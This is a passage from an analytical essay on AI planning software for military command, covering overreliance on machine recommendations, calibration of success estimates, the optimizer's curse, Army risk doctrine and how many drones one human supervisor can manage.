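Clark and colleagues, like many developers, put most of their hope in explanations. Some tools in the July 2025 experiment gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop says this made battle managers more confident. More confidence is an improvement only if the ranking is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

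One of CSBA's suggestions has the same weakness. The study recommends showing how much each unit contributes to a plan, and says this would make commanders less inclined to break up force packages. An explanation meant to win agreement would help when the package is good, but it would do harm when the commander was right to want to break it up.

Explanations seem to work better when they make mistakes easy to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that, when people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A diagram of the boats' route would do little to help the officer find a mistake, but a line beside all three plans reading "launcher position: satellite, noon" would help a lot, since she knows without any calculation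 that a truck-mounted launcher may have moved since then.

Another remedy is to make the software produce plans that differ substantially. After finding the best plan, it could look for the best plan unlike the first, even if that one scores somewhat lower. Defining "unlike" is difficult. The three plans against the quarry would have satisfied a rule based on units and directions of attack, whereas a rule that required one plan to work without the most doubtful assumption would have put the search plan on the list. Ohlund told Henley that machines provide a rich set of possibilities and keep options open as a situation develops. That may be true, but the published results include the number of options and no measure of how much they differ.

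The commander could also make her own plan before seeing the software's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including having them decide for themselves first. As a group, these measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so tired officers may not follow such a procedure voluntarily.

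This is close to the opposite of CSBA's rule, which kept players from writing plans so that they wouldn't fall back on habit. The two could be combined if the officer spent two minutes sketching how she would attack the battery, without any right to submit the sketch as an order, and then compared it with the list. If she had sketched a search and none of the three plans included one, she could ask why. But she might just choose whichever plan looked most like hers, which would lose some of the novelty that CSBA wants.

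The remaining remedy, which militaries already use, is to assign someone to object. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking in a group than one who really disagreed. A second program could also write objections to each plan with little effort, but if it works from the same satellite photograph, its objections will cover the boats and drones and not the quarry. The most useful objector is someone with separate information, like the intelligence sergeant in the Marine Corps' story who had found out that the supposed helicopters were power lines.

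None of these experiments tested commanders choosing among battle plans, so the evidence for every remedy is indirect. Based on that evidence, the easiest good measure would be to list each plan's main assumptions, with their source and age, and point out the ones all the plans share. A sketch made beforehand takes more time and would make sense for the few decisions where a mistake would be very serious. The Air Force could test both at its next experiment by planting bad plans on the lists.

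### Scrutiny as the record grows

CSBA expects commanders to do less of this checking as the control system builds a track record, and something like that is already happening on a small scale. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, told Henley that she arrived sceptical but that her trust grew when some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start.

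It is reasonable, up to a point, for officers to relax their scrutiny as the machine's plans improve. Suppose an officer catches half of the bad plans she sees and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. If 70 percent of the plans are valid, then out of 1,000 plans she rejects 150 bad ones and 35 good ones, so about four in five of her rejections are right. If 97 percent are valid, she rejects 15 bad ones and about 49 good ones, so about three in four of her rejections are wrong. Her judgment is as good as before, but she will probably notice that most of her objections are mistaken and stop making them, and then all 30 bad plans will go through.

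That might be a fair trade if the 30 were scattered at random and none of them was a disaster, but software errors tend to cluster. A program that ignores cloud will be wrong about infrared weapons whenever it is cloudy, and an officer who has seen it succeed a hundred times in clear weather has learned nothing about how it performs in cloud. The 97 percent figure has the same gap. Weather was the flaw Claude described after the second DASH experiment, and Henley reports that the simulation in the third couldn't fully include it, so people announced closed airfields and delays themselves.

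A record of how the software's plans have turned out is most useful when it is broken down by type of task and by conditions, and when it starts again after a major change to the software. It should also include what would have happened under the plans that officers rejected. CSBA's deterministic model could estimate this by replaying a turn, but a real battle can't be replayed. An overall percentage would be much easier to collect and present, but a commander who relaxed because of it would be trusting the software even in conditions where nobody had tried it.

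## Accepting risk on a machine's estimates

An officer who picks a plan also accepts the risk that it will fail and that people will die carrying it out. US doctrine reserves the decision to accept that risk for people more firmly than any other part of the work. In CSBA's scheme, however, the control system estimates the risk for the commander, so her decision depends on how good those estimates are.

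### Who may accept a risk

The 2012 edition of the Army's *Mission Command* made accepting "prudent risk" a principle for commanders. Prudent risk is deliberate exposure to injury or loss when the commander judges the result worth it. The 2019 edition calls the principle "risk acceptance". Bunker thought a machine could meet it, as did Hepworth's group, but they were rating the ability to weigh a risk and act on it, not the authority a machine would also need to accept a risk on the Army's behalf.

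The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) defines a risk decision as the choice by a commander, leader or individual to accept or refuse the risk of an action that they will take or order others to take. Commanders set a risk tolerance, the level of risk they are willing to accept. A subordinate who can't bring a risk within that level must pass the decision up to someone with the authority to make it and the resources to reduce the risk.

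The Army lets commanders decide, in their own policies, which rank may accept each level of risk. One commander might let captains accept low risks and reserve high ones for a colonel. Planners rate a harmful event's probability on a five-step scale from unlikely to frequent, and its severity on a four-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. A matrix turns each pair of ratings into low, medium, high or extremely high risk. The Joint Chiefs' manual *Joint Risk Analysis* also combines probability with consequence, and it separates risk to the mission from risk to the force.

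A control system's percentages fit this matrix badly. The U.S. Army counts complete mission failure as catastrophic, and it calls an event "likely" if it would happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures. A plan with a 0.85 chance of success fails about one time in seven. A literal reading of the matrix would rate that plan, and most attacks on a defended target, as extremely high risk. The scale works better for vehicle accidents and heat injuries, which happen often enough for the Army to have records. For combat, officers have to use judgment, and the Army advises that competence and experience "weigh higher than any set of alphanumeric codes".

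A U.S. Army article, *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken*, argues that risk management isn't working effectively, and another calls the sorting of hazards into red, amber and green subjective. A program's calculated probability will look attractive next to a colour that a staff officer chose by feel.

### What the commander sets and what comes back

CSBA's commander enters the risk she will tolerate and an estimate of the enemy, and gets back plans with a predicted chance of success.

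In the third wargame, the mosaic team used these settings deliberately. Clark and colleagues report that it began with many simultaneous attacks at low overmatch and accepted high losses, mostly of small or uncrewed units. It then concentrated on the main missile sites with much greater overmatch. After damaging them, it returned to many riskier attacks to stop the enemy from rebuilding. The mosaic force lost more platforms than the traditional force, but its losses cost less than a third as much.

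The players made real risk decisions when they accepted inexpensive losses in exchange for time. But the games calculated those losses with a deterministic model, which doesn't show how often the same attack would have gone badly. The study cites Thomas Lucas's paper on this problem, *The Stochastic Versus Deterministic Argument for Combat Simulations: Tales of When the Average Won't Do* (2000).

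Players could change their estimate of the enemy, rerun the system and see how the plans changed. Clark and colleagues say this helped players trust the system. Rerunning it is also a good way to examine a risk. In the harbour example, the officer could plan once for one launcher and again for three. If the predicted chance of success fell from 0.85 to 0.40, she would know that most of her risk came from her own guess about the enemy.

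Clark and colleagues also suggest that commanders may approve plans more quickly because they can recompose a mosaic force after an operation starts. That is reasonable if the radios work. The Army warns that an estimate of the risk remaining after precautions is valid only if forces carry those precautions out. An officer who accepts a doubtful plan because she can fix it later is treating recomposition as a precaution, and jamming could make it impossible after she has accepted the risk.

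### Checking an estimate of 80 percent

Estimates are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates predict. For example, about 80 percent of the plans rated 80 percent likely to succeed should succeed. Calibration alone doesn't make estimates useful. If 60 percent of all attacks succeed, a program that rates every plan 60 percent likely to succeed is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a commander choose between plans.

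Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they forecast rain every day and soon find out whether it fell. A navy may go decades without attacking a missile battery. If it attacked 20 of them, using plans rated at an 80 percent chance of success, and 13 attacks succeeded, the success rate would be only 65 percent, but a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about one time in twelve. The navy would need about 250 attacks to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points.

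Even the outcome of an attack can be hard to establish. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army estimated that its Patriot missiles had succeeded against about 70 percent of the Scud missiles they engaged in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, a 1992 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found the strongest kind of evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The two sets of figures use different standards of proof, so a model's predictions would depend heavily on which set it was trained on.

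Records also go out of date. Clark and colleagues describe how, in the Second World War contests between bombers and air defences and between submarines and their hunters, new devices and tactics tended to stay useful for less time than earlier ones. They expect feedback in the long-term rivalry with China and Russia to come from fewer live encounters and more modeling and simulation than in wartime. Checking a control system against a simulation shows whether two models agree, and they may agree because they share an assumption. The Army says that without feedback, leaders can't know whether their forecasts were accurate, slightly wrong or completely wrong.

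Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that neural networks' confidence became less reliable as the data moved further from what they had trained on. Using familiar data to adjust the confidence scores didn't reliably solve this. A control system calibrated on exercises in the California desert could therefore be badly calibrated in a war at sea while displaying its numbers in the same way.

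Language models have done fairly well at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It used a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

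The models of early 2025 did much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions. They answered at most about one in ten correctly and usually claimed high confidence in their wrong answers. Later models score far higher. An unconventional battle plan seems closer to these questions than to a forecast about next month's news, because little existing writing would help with it. Neither test involved combat. The Air Force's DASH percentages don't show whether a machine's probabilities are accurate, because they give the share of plans that were valid, and a valid plan can still have a wrong probability attached to it.

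### Five links at 0.9

A plan's chance of success usually depends on several estimates. Suppose a kill chain has five links (finding the target, passing on its position, deciding, firing and hitting), each with an estimated 90 percent chance of working. If the links fail independently, the chain has a 59 percent chance of working (0.9⁵). If each link's true chance is 85 percent, the chain's is 44 percent, so an error of five points per link becomes an error of 15 points for the whole chain.

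Links in a battle often fail for the same reason, such as jamming. Suppose enemy jamming breaks all five links at once 8 percent of the time, and the remaining failures are independent. If each link still works 90 percent of the time overall, the chain works 82 percent of the time. This is higher than if all failures were independent, because failures that happen together spoil fewer attempts than failures spread over different ones. If the links only ever failed together, the chain would work 90 percent of the time.

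Backups help less when a single cause can stop them all, as with the three plans that all relied on the launchers being in the quarry. If jamming stops every chain at once 20 percent of the time, adding chains cannot raise the chance that at least one works above 80 percent.

A program that treats every failure as independent can skew a comparison between a mosaic force and a conventional one. A destroyer's radar, officers and missiles share a hull and a power supply, so many of their failures happen together. A force of small boats relies on having many alternative kill chains, but those chains may all use the same radio frequencies. The program will therefore underrate the destroyer and overrate the boats.

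### The best of a thousand plans

Even if the control system's estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, so the result tends to fall short of it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose that every plan has a 0.60 chance of success, and that the software's estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.05. About two-thirds of the estimates will fall between 0.55 and 0.65. On average, the highest of three estimates will be 0.85 standard deviations above the true chance, and the highest of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it. The best of three plans will therefore have an estimate of about 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 0.64. The best of 1,000 will have an estimate of about 0.60 + 3.24 × 0.05, or 0.76, even though both plans have the same 0.60 chance of success.

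The effect weakens the commander's limit on risk as the software considers more plans. Suppose she refuses any plan with an estimated chance of success below 0.75. If the software considers three plans, the chance that a bad one gets past her limit by mistake is about 0.4 percent. If it considers 1,000, the chance is about 74 percent, even though her limit hasn't changed.

Real plans differ in quality, so a high estimate is usually partly deserved. Many of the 1,000 plans would also be near-copies with the same errors, which makes the search narrower than it looks. But the curse is worse for plans whose chances the software estimates less accurately. Suppose that half of the 1,000 plans are conventional and half are unconventional, and that the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03 for the conventional plans and 0.10 for the unconventional ones, because there are fewer records of them.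 If every plan has a true chance of 0.60, the best conventional plan will look like about 0.69 and the best unconventional one like about 0.90. CSBA wants software that recommends surprising plans, and this software would do so even though they were no better. A model trained on doctrine might give unconventional plans lower estimates in general, but the curse would still favour the ones it had overrated.

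Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the typical value for plans of its kind, and moving it further the less reliable it is. If the plans' true chances of success vary around 0.60 about as much as the estimates err, a rating of 0.76 should move halfway back, to 0.68. Engineers could build this in easily, but they would need to know how large the errors are for each kind of plan, which takes the same records as calibration.

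### How people read the numbers

Numbers are still better than the words staffs often use. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals decisions to make, with the probabilities in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, which is encouraging for CSBA. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the worst estimators. CSBA's commander does both, since she supplies her own estimate of the enemy and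 then reads the machine's estimate of the plan.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing an AI system's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their decisions more accurate. To do better than the machine, a person has to judge better than it does when its confidence is low, and a lieutenant who has never used a jamming drone may not be able to.

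Fluent text is a worse guide to a model's accuracy than a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. A planning tool built on a language model should therefore give its probability and the basis for it as separate items. A success rate of 0.65 could come from 13 of 20 similar attacks or from 1,300 of 2,000, and an officer should trust the second far more.

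### Collateral damage estimates

The US military already has a routine for accepting risk on calculated estimates. Before a planned strike, analysts estimate the harm to civilians using the method in the Joint Chiefs' *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012). They check whether civilians or protected buildings are within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or fuze would spare them. If no alternative would, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people are usually in that kind of building at that time of day. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the operation, a higher authority decides whether to strike.

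Engineers can check part of this method well by exploding the same type of bomb many times on a test range and measuring the damage. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method also depends on target information and judgment, which are much harder to test.

In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, Gregory McNeal (2011) reported that the military expected civilian harm in about 10 percent of preplanned operations and recorded it in less than 1 percent. Misidentified targets caused 70 percent of the cases where harm occurred, and weapon malfunctions caused 22 percent. In only 8 percent had a commander knowingly accepted the harm. On these figures, the estimates were too cautious, and most of the harm came from mistakes they didn't cover.

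But the record of outcomes may be wrong too. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes by the US-led coalition against the Islamic State in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases, they could find no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. McNeal's figures come from earlier campaigns, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other. Both point to misidentified targets, though. Calculating a bomb's effects correctly doesn't help if the bomb is aimed at the wrong house. A control system's estimates would fail in the same way if the launchers in the harbour example had left the quarry, however thoroughly engineers had validated the missiles' accuracy.

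### Errors that no form records

CSBA's task order has a field for the risk a commander will tolerate, and the Army's standard worksheet lists hazards, precautions and the risk that remains. Neither has a place for the chance that the estimate is wrong. For one officer and one attack, the omission may not matter much. Suppose the model gives a plan a 0.85 chance of success, but there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has a decoy missing from the model, which would cut the plan's chance to 0.20. The plan's overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.79.

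The omission matters much more for the whole force, because every cell has a copy of the same model. Suppose 20 lieutenants each launch an attack that night at the same odds. If the estimate of 0.85 is right and the attacks are independent, the chance that ten or fewer succeed is about one in 4,000. With the 10 percent chance of an unknown decoy, that chance rises to about one in ten, because the decoy would defeat most of the attacks at once. Each lieutenant could stay within his risk tolerance while the force as a whole ran a risk that nobody had accepted.

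Under Army doctrine, the overall risk of a mission can be higher than that of any single hazard in it, so a commander may rate a mission as medium risk even when every hazard is low. By the same reasoning, an officer senior enough to command all the cells should decide how many attacks may rely on one model in the same night. She could have some cells plan by hand or with different software, which would probably give worse plans on average but make a disaster less likely.

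Estimates of a plan's success also leave out some risks. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may see a complex and uncertain US force as preparation for an attack, and strike first. A plan to move 30 small boats towards a coast could have a very high chance of success and still start a war.

Unaided judgment has most of these problems too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, forecasts of American deaths commonly ran into the thousands, but 148 Americans died in battle. Officers rarely get enough feedback to calibrate their estimates, and they can share a wrong assumption as easily as copies of a program can.

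Long-standing evidence also favours formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those of a statistical rule. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies. These fields had many recorded outcomes, so the advantage may be smaller in war. But a formula is at least consistent, and software can store its forecasts for checking, while a staff officer's rating of "amber" is so vague that almost any result would fit it.

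The officer should therefore usually start from the machine's number, and change it when she knows a relevant fact that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In the harbour example, the age of the satellite photograph is that kind of fact. Meehl's research suggests that officers who lower the 0.85 just because it feels too high will usually make the estimate less accurate.

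## One person supervising many machines

An officer needs time to check plans and question estimates, and after she approves a plan she still has to watch the units carry it out. CSBA's scheme needs a few people to do this for a large force. Its control system is supposed to limit each commander's cell to what one person can manage, so someone has to work out how many units that is.

Normal practice is far from one person running a fleet. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules let a person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In 2019 DARPA described the military norm as at least one operator for each uncrewed aircraft. The agency's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tested having one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS. Those trials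 showed that the arrangement can work, but not how many aircraft an ordinary operator could handle or for how long.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again, and the operator usually spends most of that time thinking rather than pressing buttons.

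Suppose a boat in the harbour example can look after itself for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the officer's attention. It takes up 10 seconds in every 70, or one-seventh of her time, so seven boats take up all of it:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

The extra one is the boat she is dealing with while the other six run by themselves.

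One officer can supervise at most seven boats, because seven take up all her time. Several studies have found that people perform much worse when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Four boats would keep her busy 57 percent of the time, and five would keep her busy 71 percent.

Both quantities vary with the situation and the operator. Neglect time falls in crowded waters, or when an operator distrusts a machine and steps in early. Engineers could lengthen it by making the boat slower, which would raise the fan-out without getting more done. Interaction time tends to rise as the fleet grows, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. If the officer needed 15 seconds for each boat instead of 10, her ceiling would fall from seven to five.

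Researchers can measure fan-out without estimating neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than she can use and measuring the average number working at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead uses activity time, roughly how long a robot stays active after an instruction.

### Time that vehicles spend waiting

The formula assumes that the officer turns to each boat the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their revised formula is:

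Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The time an operator spends working out what to do counts as part of the interaction time. With the same 60 and 10 seconds as before, the ceiling falls quickly:

| Average wait before the operator responds | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 3 |
| 50 seconds | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people each supervised four armed drones that already had routes and targets. Nine were active-duty officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, though none had operated military drones. After about two hours of training, each person completed two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

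Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and another showed the same schedule as a timeline. A third also flagged busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier mission and 72 percent in the harder one.

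In the harder mission, the waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the display, with the smallest cut for the most automated one. The suggestions for relieving busy periods backfired, because operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. CSBA's commander could make the same mistake, since she can keep rerunning the control system in search of a better plan while her boats need attention.

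These percentages come from only three people per display. Every participant had four drones, so the study didn't test larger fleets. It used measured delays to predict how many drones one person could handle.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Performance and awareness of the situation both dropped significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain compared this result with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

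### Giving orders to groups

One way past these limits is to supervise tasks instead of vehicles. If ten drones can search a district by themselves and need supervision only as a group, the officer who could handle seven boats can handle seven groups, or 70 drones. Researchers call an interface "scale-invariant" if the operator's work stays the same no matter how many robots are in the swarm.

Researchers in DARPA's OFFSET program (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots, built interfaces that let one person direct many robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user marks on a touchscreen where the swarm should concentrate, and each rover works out its own movements. An earlier OFFSET paper, *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), argues that this approach would free the operator from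 constantly managing each robot. The researchers had not yet tested that claim and planned to measure operators' mental load later.

Supervising drones as groups reduces what the operator knows about each one. Psychologists divide situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who sees only that "group 3" is searching the northern district may understand the search well without knowing that one of the group's drones has drifted over a school. She can open a closer view, but *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many systems scatter the information over camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these in her head.

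Commanding drones in groups reduces the number of orders but not the number of breakdowns. If each of 100 drones needs a minute of individual help once an hour, helping them all would take their commander 100 minutes of every hour. Because a mosaic force's units are cheap, she could abandon a drone that gets stuck, though this would be unsafe if the drone carries a warhead or has stopped above her own troops.

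### The OFFSET swarm commander

The strongest evidence that one person can run a large swarm comes from OFFSET's last field exercise, held in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team, led by Raytheon BBN, used small commercial drones and wheeled robots. The swarm had to find and secure a valuable target while gathering information and dealing with hazards.

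The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the site as a model on a table. The commander loaded a plan the team had prepared and triggered its phases one at a time. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. This division of labor is close to CSBA's.

Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and helped build it. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results therefore show what experts can do, but are little evidence of how a lieutenant would perform after a two-week course.

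Adams and colleagues collected data over 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and a meter recorded the noise around him. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate his overall workload on a scale that runs to about 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

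Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in overload and none were in underload. Overload came in bursts. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander sent out as many vehicles as possible, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken overload that day lasted three and a half minutes.

The number of vehicles explains little of this. The shares below follow from the study's counts for six of the shifts.

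| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 1 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13th, 2:30 p.m. | 1 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | 2 | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 1 | 31 real | 0% |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | 2 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m. | 1 and 2 together | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (only commander 1 measured) |

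The highest share came with 26 simulated vehicles. The shift with the most vehicles had no measured overload, although two people shared the work. Faults and fiddly tasks seem to have mattered more than the number of vehicles. The longest overload of the exercise, just over four minutes, came on 17 November, while a failing radio network kept nearly all the vehicles on the ground.

The commanders' own accounts fit this. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. In one case, he had to launch only simulated drones from a list that mixed them with real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. He was also overloaded when the vehicles' position reports fell half a minute or more behind.

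CSBA expects jamming to cause these conditions. An officer may be able to run 100 units while the software is assigning them properly, but only a handful once the position reports become outdated and she has to check each boat herself. If the control system sizes her cell for when the software is working well, the cell will be far too large for her when it isn't.

The 3 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues didn't measure visual workload, which is probably the largest part of the job. Instead, they used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. An average makes busy minutes look calmer and idle minutes look busier, so it could hide both overload and underload. On the other hand, the researchers think stress, which raises heart rate, inflated their estimates of physical effort. The commanders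 usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

The "100 robots" figure includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles during the visitors' 35 minutes, and simulated ones brought the total to 103. These totals count every vehicle used over a period, including many that had returned to the launch area for new batteries or were out of the game after meeting a simulated hazard.

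He also had help from other people, who prepared the plan, ran the assignment software, changed the batteries and watched for safety. A team leader sometimes told him which tasks to order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), written by researchers who also took part in OFFSET, describes dividing the work among five roles, which looks more like a small military unit than one person with a hundred robots. The swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan, while a separate swarm operator directed the swarm. An engineer monitored the health of the robots, and an operations officer led the support staff in the field.

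Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the same question with "Absolutely" and looks ahead to delivery drones. The study makes that prospect more plausible than older research did. In IEEE Spectrum, Adams recalls that in earlier experiments, adding ground robots raised the operator's workload and often made overall performance worse. She notes that aircraft meet fewer obstacles than ground robots, and most of the OFFSET vehicles flew. But the exercise didn't compare one commander with a team of two or three under the same conditions, so it can't show whether one was the right number.

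### Newer trials and interfaces

A mosaic commander's force also changes size as units sink, lose contact or join from another cell. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 members of the public, recruited online, seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

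When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. This pattern disappeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually. That is sensible for planned reinforcements, but a commander can't control how quickly the enemy destroys her machines. The task also tested only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of that, leaving people to assign tasks and handle new problems.

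The interface affects how demanding it feels to control a swarm. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants steered a swarm either by remote control or through a shepherding interface that handled the low-level movements. They then rated the workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Shepherding felt less demanding, scoring 9.66 on the 21-point scale against 11.87 for remote control. The difference was statistically significant but moderate, and people using shepherding still had to watch the shape of the swarm and decide when to change commands.

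Interfaces that use language models also try to improve fan-out, by shortening the time it takes to give an order. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot able to follow elaborate instructions might take so much effort to instruct that the gain would disappear. For example, if an officer took two minutes to write an order that kept a group of boats busy for ten, her fan-out would be 600 ÷ 120 + 1, or 6. If she could speak the same order in 20 seconds, it would be 31. But she should also check how the software interpreted her words, and if that took another 40 seconds, her fan-out would drop to 11. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator depends on this check being quick.

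Evidence on one person supervising many machines is limited. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which seven people worked with a simulated rescue drone and rated its baseline and AI-assisted versions for mental demand, effort and frustration. Such ratings can show that an interface feels easier to use, but not whether people notice when the model has misunderstood them.

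Flight trials with combat aircraft are at an even earlier stage. The US Air Force's first two collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In October General Atomics, which builds one of them, arranged a demonstration in which an F-22 pilot directed a different drone, an MQ-20, from a tablet in the cockpit. The company presented this as a success, and it probably was, but it involved only one drone. A fighter pilot also has to fly her own aircraft, so she has less attention to spare than the swarm commander at Fort Campbell had.

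The combat evidence from Ukraine comes mostly from people who make or use the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer to let small groups of drones coordinate their own attacks. An officer told the paper that his unit usually flew three drones this way with a planner, an operator and a navigator, and that the same job would otherwise have taken nine people. If that is right, the software cut the crew by two-thirds, which matters a great deal to an army short of soldiers. The unit still used one person for each drone.

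### Too little to do

Better automation can leave a supervisor with almost nothing to do for long periods, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of them.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013), participants supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half of the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and the second-best did well by switching regularly between the task and other things. Distracted supervisors can therefore still perform well,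 but switching works only if problems can wait until the supervisor next looks at the screen.

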